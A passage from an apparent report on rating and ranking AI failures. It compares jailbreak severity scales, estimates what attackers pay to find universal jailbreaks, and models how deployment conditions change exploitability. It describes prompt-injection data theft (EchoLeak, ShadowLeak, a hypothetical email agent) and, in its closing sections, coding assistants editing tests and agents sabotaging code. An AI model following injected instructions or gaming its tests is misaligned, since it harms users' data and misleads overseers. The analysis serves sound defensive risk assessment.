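The comparison also becomes circular if other companies' models count as existing tools even when attackers would have to jailbreak those too. Suppose the same jailbreak works on five companies' equally capable models. Each company could score the jailbreak's capability gain as zero because the other four models are available, even though attackers would be less capable if all five companies fixed it. The companies would need to compare the five jailbroken models with the tools that would remain if none of the five could be jailbroken.

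The jailbreak Amazon reported would probably score low on capability gain if Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right. Anthropic's scale therefore gives the most weight to the factor that favoured Anthropic in its dispute with the government. Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is still sensible, but someone other than the developer should make the comparison. Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that AI companies listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of their findings and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

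### Why assessors can only raise a level

After calculating a CJS level, an assessor can use judgment to raise it but not to lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: the jailbreak produced something dangerous enough to need a response by itself, such as Log4Shell before it was discovered; the jailbreak has no near-term fix; or it is much more dangerous when combined with other known jailbreaks. Assessors can also raise the level for other reasons.

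This rule makes it harder for a company to play down a jailbreak of its own model. The threat metric in CVSS 4.0 works in the opposite direction and can only lower a score. A new CJS assessment can still produce a lower level when the available tools improve, as in the Log4Shell example.

A company whose chatbot has no access to tools or private data might consider a CJS-3 jailbreak a minor problem for its own product, but under this restriction it cannot lower the level to reflect that. It needs a separate estimate of exploitability in its deployment. A single company-wide deadline for every CJS-3 jailbreak would ignore differences in exploitability.

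If assessors often raise levels, many jailbreaks could end up near the top of the scale, as many software flaws do under CVSS. Overrating jailbreaks may also lead developers to add broader filters that block legitimate work. Resilient Cyber's article reports that its author asked Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks, and a classifier moved the conversation to an older model, Opus 4.8.

### Other scales for AI failures

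In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS and lists its criteria as capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. Ferreira's list does not include discoverability, and a scale without it would give a secret jailbreak and a published one the same rating.

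The proposals also have different backers. The Forum's members include OpenAI and Meta, which Resilient Cyber does not name among Anthropic's partners. A scale from the Forum may therefore be more likely to spread across the industry, although the companies behind it would still be rating failures in their own models.

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) covers data poisoning, model manipulation and misaligned agents as well as jailbreaks, according to Resilient Cyber's description of version 0.8. It initially focuses on the risks of AI agents and, like CVSS, produces a numerical score that includes exploitability factors. The project has also incorporated SSVC's decision-tree approach. Its founding members come from AI companies, banks and government agencies, including Anthropic, JP Morgan and the US National Security Agency. Resilient Cyber's article recommends OWASP as the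 most natural home for a common jailbreak scale, but its writer is also a founding member of AIVSS.

Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems uses named ratings instead of a number. For prompt injection, the rating depends on what the manipulated response can do in the product. An attack that steals another user's data without any action by that user is more severe than one that requires a click, while an attack that affects only the attacker has little or no severity. The email assistant that forwards invoices to a stranger would rank well above a chatbot whose user tricks it into insulting them. Unlike CJS, this classification includes some deployment conditions from the start.

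0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for generative AI, scores jailbreak techniques by how many models and developers they affect, how many forbidden subjects they can unlock, and how complete and accurate the model's answers are. The score does not account for whether attackers could get the same answers elsewhere.

| Scale | Harm | Ease of attack | Observed exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's CJS | Capability gain, breadth | Ease of weaponization, discoverability | Not used |
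| Frontier Model Forum | Capability gains, scope | Ease of deployment | Not on Ferreira's list |
| OWASP's AIVSS | Severity assessment | Exploitability factors | SSVC, which it draws on, asks about it |
| Microsoft's classification | Effect on other users and their data | Whether a user has to act | Not used |
| 0DIN's score | Quality of answers, number of subjects | Number of models and developers affected | Not used |

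The choice of scale can reverse the ranking of two jailbreaks. Suppose one works on ten models from five companies but unlocks only information that anyone can find online. Another works on a single model but lets that model find vulnerabilities that no other tool can. The first could score higher on 0DIN but would be CJS-0, while the second could reach a high CJS level. 0DIN's approach helps a bounty programme reward techniques that many developers need to know about. Capability gain is more relevant to a developer deciding which jailbreak to fix first.

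### Older scoring systems applied to attacks on language models

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) tests whether existing scoring systems can distinguish between attacks on language models. It uses 56 attacks, eight from each of seven types, including prompt injection, model theft, poisoned training data, and white-box and black-box jailbreaks. White-box jailbreaks require access to a model's inner workings, while black-box jailbreaks require only the ability to send it prompts.

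One paper scored every attack with CVSS, SSVC, DREAD and the OWASP Risk Rating. DREAD averages five scores: damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The OWASP Risk Rating, a general method for software that is separate from AIVSS, multiplies likelihood by impact. Its likelihood questions cover attackers' skill, motivation, opportunity and numbers.

Manual scoring could have taken months or even years, so three AI systems supplied the scores: GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI. The researchers reviewed the reasoning, corrected misunderstandings and averaged the results. They found "minimal variation" between attacks and concluded that many of the questions in these systems are unsuitable for attacks on language models. The ranges for the two kinds of jailbreak are fairly narrow:

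| Scoring system | Eight white-box jailbreaks | Eight black-box jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| DREAD | 5.8 to 7.8 | 6.6 to 7.8 |
| CVSS | 6.9 to 8.5 | 5.4 to 8.2 |
| OWASP Risk Rating | 1.9 to 3.6 | 3.0 to 3.8 |

SSVC put six of the eight white-box jailbreaks in its most urgent category, "immediate", so it would be little help to a team with time to fix only two.

One reason for the narrow ranges is that the jailbreaks share several CVSS answers. All 16 work over a network, have a low impact on confidentiality and have no impact on availability, so three of the eight base metrics do not affect the ranking. The OWASP Risk Rating includes more relevant questions about attackers, but the answers barely differ. Seven of the eight black-box jailbreaks scored 8 out of 10 for motivation, and the other scored 9. An assessor who has only a research paper describing an attack has little basis for estimating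 how much criminals want to use it.

The scoring method may also have hidden real differences. Averaging three scores reduces the effect of outliers, and the eight attacks within each type were already similar. However, GPT-4o initially gave the first two white-box jailbreaks identical scores under the OWASP Risk Rating. It changed some of them after the researchers asked for distinct evaluations, so part of the remaining variation may come from that request.

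Mansour Bahar and Wazan checked their method by having the AI systems score nine software vulnerabilities that already had published scores, and they report close agreement. The AI systems' CVSS answers matched the published record for seven of the nine. For SSVC, all four answers matched for only one. The CVSS result may also overstate how well the AI systems score vulnerabilities, because these dated from 2014 to 2019 and the systems could have seen the published scores in training.

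Some of the CVSS scores for jailbreaks don't match the answers listed beside them. Under the version 3.1 formula, the answers for the lowest-scoring black-box jailbreak produce a score of 3.7, but the study reports 5.4. The study may have averaged the three systems' final scores separately from their answers, which would explain the difference. The exact ranges are therefore less reliable than the finding that many answers were identical.

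The study had no records of which attacks people had used, so it could not test whether the rankings predicted exploitation. One pair of results suggests a problem with CVSS, which gave 7.5 to the strings of characters that Zou and colleagues computed using gradients and 6.5 to DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a role-play prompt that ordinary users shared online. DAN needs no technical skill, while Apruzzese and colleagues found no one outside research using gradients to attack AI. The OWASP Risk Rating scored DAN slightly higher, at 3.8 to 3.6. One pair cannot establish which scoring system is better, but a proper test could use many such comparisons.

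### Whether the new scales repeat the mistakes of CVSS

Resilient Cyber argues that a jailbreak scale could have the same problem as CVSS, whose base scores most organisations used without adding any context. A jailbreak scale would need details of which systems and data the model can reach, what it can do without human approval, and what would happen if an attack succeeded. Resilient Cyber expects that most organisations won't add these details either.

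None of the new scales has a proven link to exploitation, and CJS has no axis for whether a jailbreak is being exploited. A jailbreak that criminals use every day could get the same level as one that only researchers have tried. The discoverability score partly compensates, since attackers are more likely to use a technique they can find. Public exploit code helps EPSS predict attacks, so discoverability may be one of the better predictors. But CJS adds it to the other three scores without any evidence about how much each should count.

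A defender of the new scales can reply that a shared vocabulary has to come first, because nobody yet has the data to build an EPSS for jailbreaks. Anthropic says it has the more modest aim of getting developers and governments to describe a jailbreak's risk in consistent terms. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, also describes the scale as an aid to discussion between companies and governments.

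The Fable 5 episode supports this reply up to a point. The word "jailbreak" covers both a trick that unlocks routine security work and one that gives a novice the abilities of an expert. Under a common scale, both sides would have been expected to compare Fable 5 with other models before arguing about the danger. The scale might not have prevented the controls, since the government also objected to Anthropic's conduct, and the two sides could have disagreed about the comparison itself.

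The history of CVSS supports only part of the argument. CVSS appeared 14 years before the first version of EPSS, so a vocabulary for severity did come before a model of exploitation. But EPSS relied much more on CVE numbers and attack records than on CVSS scores. For AI failures, consistent identifiers and attack records are likely to contribute more to a future prediction model than an agreed severity level.

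A shared vocabulary is also useful only if different people apply it the same way. In Mansour Bahar and Wazan's study, Perplexity AI rated the effect of the same jailbreaks on confidentiality differently under CVSS and the OWASP Risk Rating. Anthropic and its partners could test for this problem without exploitation data by giving 20 jailbreaks to assessors from several companies, a government agency and an independent laboratory, and comparing their scores on each axis. If the assessors disagreed about capability gain, the companies would know to define it more precisely before anyone attached deadlines to the levels.

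Who controls a scale affects whether outsiders will trust its results. Resilient Cyber compares a scale controlled by AI developers to software companies rating their own flaws, and recommends moving the work to a body with wider membership. It also warns that if each company and regulator had its own scale, deployers would have to translate between them. Anthropic has invited criticism of its draft and opened a programme for researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5, but its published rules do not require an independent assessor.

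Teams can use these scales now if they keep the score on each axis as well as the total. For a jailbreak, the failure record should include these scores, the date, the assessor and the tools used for comparison. The team can then update the capability gain score when a new model appears, or the discoverability score when someone publishes the technique. If the team later gets exploitation data, it can check which scores predicted attacks. The overall level alone is enough for a quick warning to another company, but it should not determine the order of repairs.

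## Estimating how hard a failure is to exploit in a given deployment

Anthropic's jailbreak scale scores how easily an attacker can find a technique and turn it into an attack. A team that runs a product also needs to know whether attacking that product would be worth the effort. That depends on the resources an attack requires, how often it works, what the attacker gains, and which safeguards the deployer has added.

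### The attacker's arithmetic

Suppose each attempt costs an attacker c and succeeds with probability p. If the attempts are independent, the attacker needs 1/p of them on average, so:

Expected cost of one success = c / p

If an attempt costs $2 and works 1% of the time, the expected cost of a success is $200. However, an attacker who spends $200 on 100 attempts still has a 37% chance of failing every time.

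Many services ban accounts that send suspicious requests. If each failed attempt carries a probability b of a ban, then:

Chance of success before a ban = p / [p + (1 − p) × b]

If each failed attempt carries a 5% chance of a ban, every attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 4.95% chance of getting the account banned. The attacker keeps trying until one of these happens, so the chance of succeeding before being banned is 1 / (1 + 4.95), or about 17%.

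An attacker who can open new accounts will need about six on average. If each account costs $20, the expected cost of the attack rises from $200 to about $319. If the service checks identity documents and a usable false identity costs $500, the expected cost is about $3,175, roughly ten times as much, although the model is no harder to jailbreak.

These formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. If a filter always blocks a certain prompt, sending it 100 times is no better than sending it once. The formulas can also overstate the difficulty, because an attacker who finds a prompt that works can often reuse it. Someone who spends $200 finding a jailbreak and uses it 1,000 times pays 20 cents per use, and someone who copies it from a public forum pays almost nothing.

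An attacker compares the cost of an exploit with the expected gain. A fraudster who expects to make $150 from a single success has no reason to spend $200 on it. Even if the gain is $5,000, the fraudster will choose another method if it achieves the same thing for $50. An attacker who wants money will therefore pay no more for an exploit than the gain or the price of the cheapest alternative, whichever is lower. Some attackers want notoriety or mass casualties instead, and for them the price of an alternative is easier to estimate than the gain.

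Contests provide realistic values for p. Gray Swan, a company that pays people to attack AI models, publishes results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In its November 2026 contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, 2.8% of which got past a model's safeguards. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. At $2 an attempt, one success would cost about $667 on the most resistant model and $18 on the least resistant.

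An average like 2.8% hides large differences between attackers. Only 1,179 of the participants (26%) succeeded, and they averaged 133 successes each. Some of the others may have given up after a few messages, but skill probably explains part of the difference. A deployer worried about casual users should assume a lower p than one worried about specialists.

### What it costs to break four models' safeguards

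One success may not be enough for an attacker who needs help with a long project. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. They define this as a jailbreak that works on at least 75% of harmful requests in a given field, and they tested four leading models in July 2026.

The researchers generated 1,000 jailbreaks by combining known techniques at random, and a specialist designed another 500 by hand. To save money, the researchers tested them all in stages. They first tried each jailbreak on eight harmful requests per field. If it worked on at least half of them, they tried it on 24 new requests, and they tried the jailbreaks that passed that stage on a full set of 72.

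Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, while the specialist's versions produced 385. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 18 and 231. Neither approach found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

To turn these results into dollars, Timm and colleagues imagined an attacker who tests random jailbreaks one at a time. The attacker tries each one on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and otherwise tests it on about 100 to check that it is reliable. The estimated cost is roughly the price per request times the number of requests per jailbreak times the number of jailbreaks the attacker has to try. They also adjusted for jailbreaks that were minor variations of each other, because ten versions of one idea give an attacker fewer independent chances than ten different ideas.

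| Field | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

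An attacker who skipped the quick test and ran every jailbreak on the full sample would pay 5 to 11 times as much in the fields where the researchers found universal jailbreaks. The estimate therefore depends on how efficiently the attacker tests jailbreaks, as well as on the model.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), divides the total spent by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which gives lower figures: $58 for Grok 4.5, under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and $24 for Grok's cyber safeguards alone. The choice of method affects how fields compare, since cyber is Grok's cheapest field in the announcement but the most expensive of the four broken fields in the table. The order of the models, however, stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried.

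The "over $14,200" entries come from a statistical rule. If none of 1,000 random jailbreaks works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would work, and the researchers calculated the cost of searching at that rate. The limit is the same for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol because it depends on how much testing the researchers did, so it cannot show which model is more secure. It also covers only random search, not attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which are often more powerful.

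The dollar figures cover only what the attacker pays to use the model. They leave out the attacker's time, the cost of building FAR.AI's testing tools and the cost of replacing banned accounts. Someone without those tools would probably pay more. But the automated judge missed about 24% of the responses that human reviewers considered successful jailbreaks, so the tests may have overlooked some jailbreaks that worked. Timm and colleagues recommend using the figures to compare models rather than treating them as actual prices.

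They also did not check whether the answers were accurate, so a jailbreak that produces detailed but wrong instructions could count as a success even though it would be of little use to an attacker.

For a developer with a long list of jailbreaks, the most useful result may be the difference in cost between models. According to the announcement, attackers who meet resistance will try other models until one works. If a less secure model can do the same work for $58, few attackers have a reason to spend thousands of dollars on a more secure one. The developer of the more secure model can then expect less exploitation, though the public is no safer. This argument does not apply to a company whose email agent obeys hidden instructions, because an attacker who wants that company's files cannot get them from someone else's model.

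### Expert hours and the type of harm

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures how long its specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. According to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they had found one for every system they had tested. They needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known technique that unlocked one model's help with biological misuse, but more than seven hours for another model released six months later, which required them to invent a new technique.

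At an assumed $150 an hour, the labour for these times would cost $25 and about $1,050. Labour can therefore cost more than the model use that FAR.AI counted. The Institute's results also suggest caution about the $14,200 limit, because experts who adapt their attacks may find a jailbreak that a random search would miss. But the two organisations tested different models at different times, so their numbers do not contradict each other.

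The type of harm can matter as much as the choice of model. The Institute's *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Some companies add filters that screen only for particular dangers, which leaves the model much easier to exploit for other harms. FAR.AI's results for Grok 4.5 fit this pattern, since its biological safeguards held while its chemical ones broke for about $100. A team should therefore estimate exploitability separately for each type of harm.

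Davies also reported times ranging from about 30 minutes to five hours across different companies' models, and called time a "pretty rough metric". The time needed depends on who is attacking and what they already know. The Institute expects a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a comparable attack.

A model's capability is also a weak predictor of how hard it is to jailbreak. The Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks collected in a public contest. GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). More capable models tended to be slightly more resistant, but the Institute attributes most of the improvement to companies' investment in safeguards.

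An upgrade can reduce a weakness in one field while leaving it similar or worse in others. In Timm and colleagues' comparison of Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the specialist's universal jailbreaks for biological misuse fell from 10 to zero, while the numbers in the other fields were similar or higher. A team that replaces its model should estimate exploitability again, even if the new model is better in other respects.

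### Predicting susceptibility from a few prompts

Few deployers can hire experts for seven hours whenever they change a model or its instructions. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) tested a cheaper method. They used data from 79 models that had already answered 2,622 test prompts, mostly jailbreak attempts, and tried to predict a new model's performance from its answers to a small sample of those prompts.

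Their method converts each model's answers into lists of numbers that represent what the answers mean. Models that answer in similar ways are close together, so the researchers can estimate a new model's susceptibility from the models closest to it. They then combine this estimate with the share of sample prompts that succeeded against the new model, giving that share more weight as the sample grows.

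To test the method, they repeatedly split the models into 50 with known results and 29 treated as new, then tried to identify the most susceptible quarter. They measured performance by the area under the coverage-efficiency curve, as in the tests of EPSS. A random ranking would score about 0.25, while the method scored 0.84 with 10 prompts and 0.94 with 50.

The comparison with other models helps most when the sample is tiny. Compared with counting successes alone, it reduced the average error in the predicted success rate by about 5 percentage points with five prompts, but by only 0.3 points with 50. A deployer that has no results from other models can therefore send 50 varied prompts, count the successes and get an estimate that is nearly as accurate.

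Running the full set may not be expensive either. Another experiment in the same study used about 1.5 million requests and cost around $1,000. At that price, sending all 2,622 prompts to one model would cost less than $2. The shortcut is more valuable for a company with hundreds of configurations, or for agents that take several minutes per test.

Helm and colleagues also tested one small model, Gemma 3 4B, with 100 system prompts, the standing instructions that a deployer gives a model. Depending on the prompt, 22% to 80% of attacks succeeded. A published test of a model can therefore be a poor guide to a product built on it, and deployers should test the model with their own system prompt.

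These predictions estimate the average success rate of a fixed set of prompts. They do not estimate how much effort a determined attacker would need, because such an attacker adapts after each failure. The main scoring rule counted an answer as a success if it was at least 10 characters long and contained none of 30 refusal phrases, so a useless answer could count. Ratings by an AI judge gave lower success rates but a similar ranking of the models.

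The method is best for deciding which configurations need a closer look. If 40 of 50 prompts succeed, the team knows that the product is easy to jailbreak, but even if none succeeds, an expert might still be able to jailbreak it.

### How deployment conditions change exploitability

Most published tests examine a model as its developer offers it. To estimate how exploitable a failure is in a particular product, a team has to consider who can attack the product and what they could do with it.

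A sensible first step is to consider how many people have access. A public chatbot has more potential attackers than an internal tool for 40 employees who log in under their own names. The kind of access also matters. A customer who connects a program directly to a model can often control more of its input, including the system prompt and earlier messages, than someone typing into a chat window. The UK AI Security Institute warns that letting customers train a model further can introduce more weaknesses.

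If the model reads untrusted material, people without accounts can attack it too. For example, if the 40 employees use their tool to summarise web pages, anyone who can publish a web page can try to give the model instructions. The team should list everything the model reads, including attachments, search results and the output of other programs, and note who can write to each. Exploitability falls if the company restricts these sources or removes hidden text, which stopped all the GitHub attacks that Nakibly and Babo tested.

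Tools and permissions mainly affect what an attacker gains. An attacker gains little from a model that can only write replies, but one that can transfer money or change code may be worth a lot of effort. The software developer Willison (2025) identifies a particularly dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents an attacker from using prompt injection to steal data in this way, but the attacker might still do other damage, such as deleting files.

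Requiring a person to approve risky actions also makes a failure harder to exploit, but only if that person reads the requests. Someone who sees 50 requests a day may start approving them without reading them.

Automation lowers the cost of each attempt. If someone earning $12 an hour spends 10 minutes on an attempt, it costs $2. If a script can do it for 2 cents, the expected cost per success at a 1% success rate falls from $200 to $2. Automation is less useful when accounts can send only a limited number of requests or when a step requires a victim to act.

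Account checks matter only if the attacker needs an account, and bans work only if the service notices failed attacks. In the earlier example, the attacker had a 17% chance of succeeding before a ban. If each failed attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of triggering a ban instead of 1 in 20, the attacker's chance of success rises to about 50%.

Account checks offer little protection against prompt injection, because the person who writes the malicious text does not have to log in to the victim's account. An attacker can also subscribe to the same product, practise on their own inbox and send the victim only a version that works. The victim's company would then see none of the failed attempts.

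Open weights remove most of these obstacles. People who download a model can run it without account checks or request limits, switch off any separate filters and cheaply train it to stop refusing. The developer cannot patch their copies, so a jailbreak remains exploitable for as long as people have copies and find them useful. The developer therefore has to rank the model's failures before release. A company that builds a product on open weights can still fix that product, but attackers can study the same model privately before they attack it.

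Open models also reduce what an attacker gains from jailbreaking a closed one. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute cited estimates that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed models. If that gap persists, an ability that attackers can get today only by jailbreaking a closed model may be available from an open model within a year.

### The same failure in a chatbot and an email agent

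Suppose two products use the same model, which obeys hidden instructions in 2% of the messages that contain them. One is a chatbot without tools. The other is an agent that reads its user's incoming email and can send files.

| Condition | Chatbot without tools | Email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who can attack | Someone whose text a user pastes into the chat | Anyone who knows the user's address |
| Untrusted material | Only what users paste | Every incoming message |
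| Tools and permissions | Can only reply to the user | Can open files and send them |
| Automation | Each attack needs a user's help | One script can send thousands of messages |
| Account checks | Do not stop the author of the text | Do not stop the sender, though a spam filter might |
| Likely result | A misleading summary | Stolen files |

Suppose an attacker sends malicious emails to 10,000 people. If all of them use the agent and every message arrives, the agent reads 10,000 messages and obeys the instructions in about 200, each of which could result in stolen files. If they use the chatbot instead, it reads only the messages that people paste in. If one person in 200 does so, the chatbot reads 50 messages and obeys the instructions in about one, which produces only a misleading summary.

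The agent's failure is therefore 200 times as likely to be exploited in this example, and the harm is greater. A test of the model alone would have given both products the same 2%.

The agent's deployer can lower the risk without changing the model. If a spam filter stops 90% of the messages, successful attacks fall from 200 to 20. If the agent also has to ask its user before sending a file to a new address, and users wrongly approve one request in 10, about two remain. This assumes that the two safeguards fail independently. A message that looks like ordinary business correspondence might get past both the filter and the user, so more than two attacks could succeed.

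The numbers here are invented, but a deployer can replace most of them with measurements. The deployer can count the external messages the agent reads, send test injections to see how often the model obeys them, and check how often employees approve suspicious requests. The number of likely attackers is harder to measure, so the deployer should use a range for it.

Deployers should also check whether a chatbot "without tools" has no way to send data out. Some chat programs automatically load images or links in a reply. An attacker can exploit this by getting the model to put private information in a link's address, so that the program sends the information to the attacker's server when it loads the link. If the chatbot also has access to company documents, it has all three parts of Willison's combination.

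### Laboratory attacks on commercial cars

A failure that is easy to exploit in the lab can be much harder to exploit in a finished product. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, using attacks on cars that read road signs. Earlier researchers had designed stickers that made signs invisible to image-recognition models. The stickers also worked against research models that hadn't been used to design them, with an average success rate of 51.6%.

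Wang and colleagues recreated three of these attacks and tested them on four commercial cars from 2023 and 2024. They used stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs, depending on which signs each car could recognise, and created each attack with two research models. They tested each of the resulting 30 combinations three times. An attack counted as successful only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed to know about it.

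Two of the 30 combinations worked every time and the rest never did, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. Both successful combinations hid a stop sign from the same car, which still recognized speed limit signs under every attack.

The researchers think the success rate was low partly because many cars keep signs in memory. Three of the four cars still had a sign in memory 60 seconds after the researchers hid it, and cleared it only after driving past its location. In the research on individual models, an attack could count as effective if it fooled the model in most of the images taken as a car approached. But a car with such a memory needs to recognise the sign only once, so the same attack could fail on the road.

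Suppose the car has 10 independent chances to recognise a sign and the sticker works 90% of the time. The sticker will work all 10 times with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If it works 50% of the time, that probability falls to about 0.1%. Successive images from a moving car are not independent, so the drop may be smaller in practice. When Wang and colleagues accounted for memory when evaluating earlier attacks, some success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew the model's inner workings.

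Memory makes an attack easier when the attacker wants a car to see a sign that isn't there, because fooling the car once is enough. With 10 independent chances, each with a 50% success rate, the attack would work 99.9% of the time. Because the same memory makes other attacks harder, a deployer cannot reduce all laboratory success rates by the same factor.

But memory cannot explain all the results. The one car that did not remember signs resisted every attack on it, while the car that attackers could fool did remember them. Differences between the commercial and research models probably mattered too. The tests covered only one car model from each of four brands, in sunny weather at 5 mph, so the 6.67% figure may not apply to other cars or conditions.

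A manufacturer needs to test its own car before dismissing an attack that seldom works on other products. In the original research, one of the two successful attacks had fooled other models less than 20% of the time and the other less than half the time, but both worked in all three runs against this car.

Even a reliable attack may not attract many attackers if there is an easier way to cause the same harm. Someone who wants drivers to miss a stop sign can remove or cover it, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works on more cars, including those driven by people. The stickers might still appeal to an attacker who wants to go unnoticed.

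### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak shows how a team can compare an estimate of exploitability with evidence of actual attacks. The company Aim Security discovered this flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions. When Copilot later retrieved the email while helping its user, it could follow the instructions, collect private information and put it in a request to the attacker's server, without the user clicking on anything.

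Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and it became public in June as CVE-2025-32711. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists two CVSS scores, 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the NVD. Both include the maximum exploitability score of 3.9. They differ on impact because Microsoft judged that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some data, while the NVD did not.

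The deployment conditions also suggested high exploitability. Anyone could send an email, Copilot had access to private data, and there was a way to send that data out. CISA judged that attackers could automate the attack and that its technical impact would be "total".

Yet there is no public evidence that anyone exploited it. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft knew of no exploitation outside research. CISA's assessment also lists exploitation as "none", but it dates from 14 June 2025, three days after the CVE became public, so it is weak evidence about later exploitation.

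Microsoft was in the best position to look for attacks because it runs the service, though it also had an interest in finding none. Customers may have had little evidence themselves. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. The stolen data was sent from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and their company's security software might not have recorded the theft. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there was no evidence of a campaign against the public.

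EPSS is also a poor guide to the danger of EchoLeak, both before and after the fix. On 16 November 2026 it gave the flaw a 7.2% probability of exploitation, higher than about 94% of CVEs, although Microsoft had fixed it on its own servers more than a year earlier and customers had nothing left to repair. The EPSS sensors are also poorly placed to detect malicious emails aimed at Copilot.

There are several possible reasons nobody seems to have exploited EchoLeak. Aim Security may have found it before any criminals did, and the details stayed private until a fix was available. Criminals could also use ordinary phishing to break into the same mailboxes. Or they may have used EchoLeak without anyone noticing.

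A company that finds a similar failure in its own email agent should fix it without waiting for evidence of exploitation, because outsiders can easily reach the agent and the company may not be able to detect a successful attack. To fill in the exploitation field of the failure record, whoever holds the agent's logs should search them for requests that sent private data to unfamiliar addresses. If only the provider has the logs, the company should ask what the provider searched and which dates it covered.

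## Ranking misaligned behaviour that needs no attacker

When a coding assistant edits the tests it should pass, nobody is attacking it, so an attacker's costs and gains do not help a team estimate how likely harm is. The likelihood depends instead on how often ordinary use presents the situation that triggers the behaviour, how often the model then misbehaves, and whether it has the access to do harm. Multiplying these by the volume of use gives the expected number of harmful events in a period:

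Expected harmful events = N × s × m × a

Here N is the number of tasks or conversations, s is the share that present the triggering situation, m is the share of those in which the model misbehaves, and a is the share of misbehaviours in which it has enough access to cause harm.

Suppose programmers give a coding assistant 2 million tasks a month, and in 2% of them (40,000) the program cannot pass its tests without a difficult rewrite. The assistant edits the tests in 5% of these cases (2,000), and in 10% of those (200) it can put the result into a live product without anyone reviewing it. That makes 200 harmful events a month. Training that halves how often the assistant edits tests would reduce this to 100, while making the test files read-only would reduce it to zero, even if the model still tried to edit them.

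Multiplying averages can give the wrong answer when the factors are related. Suppose half of the triggering situations occur in practice projects, where edited tests do no harm, and half in live products, where they always do. If the assistant misbehaves 1% of the time in practice projects and 9% in live ones, multiplying the average misbehaviour rate (5%) by the average for access (50%) gives harm in 2.5% of situations, but the true figure is 4.5%. A team should therefore calculate the product separately for each deployment and add up the results.

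A developer can estimate from logs of real use how often the situation arises, and can see from a list of permissions what the model could damage. Constructed tests usually measure only the misbehaviour rate. For example, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud while acting as agents in high-stakes scenarios. Such a test can reveal a serious failure, but before ranking that failure, a developer also needs to know how often customers' agents encounter similar scenarios.

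### Rare behaviour at scale

If a model misbehaves with probability p in each conversation, and the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one case in n conversations is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A behaviour that occurs at a rate of one in a million conversations has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a million conversations. On a service with ten million conversations a day, it would occur about ten times daily. It would have only a 1% chance of appearing in a trial of 10,000 conversations.

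The same failure can therefore deserve a different rank at different companies. A deployer with 10,000 conversations a day would wait 100 days on average for a case that the large service sees ten times a day. The rank also depends on what the model can access, since a company that may tolerate ten misleading summaries a day would not tolerate ten deleted databases.

Real cases often come in clusters, because many users send similar requests and a single update can change the model's behaviour for all of them. An average of ten cases a day could mean none for a month and then 300 in a day. Clustering does not change the expected number of cases, but it makes a month without cases weaker evidence that the behaviour has gone away.

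### Forecasting behaviour that a test has not produced

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for forecasting failures too rare to appear in the test itself. The method estimates each test query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. A query that produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, but it would almost certainly look safe if tried only once.

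Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. The forecast therefore concerns Q(n), the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. It serves as an estimate for the riskiest of n queries. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that for large n it should roughly follow this pattern:

−log Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ

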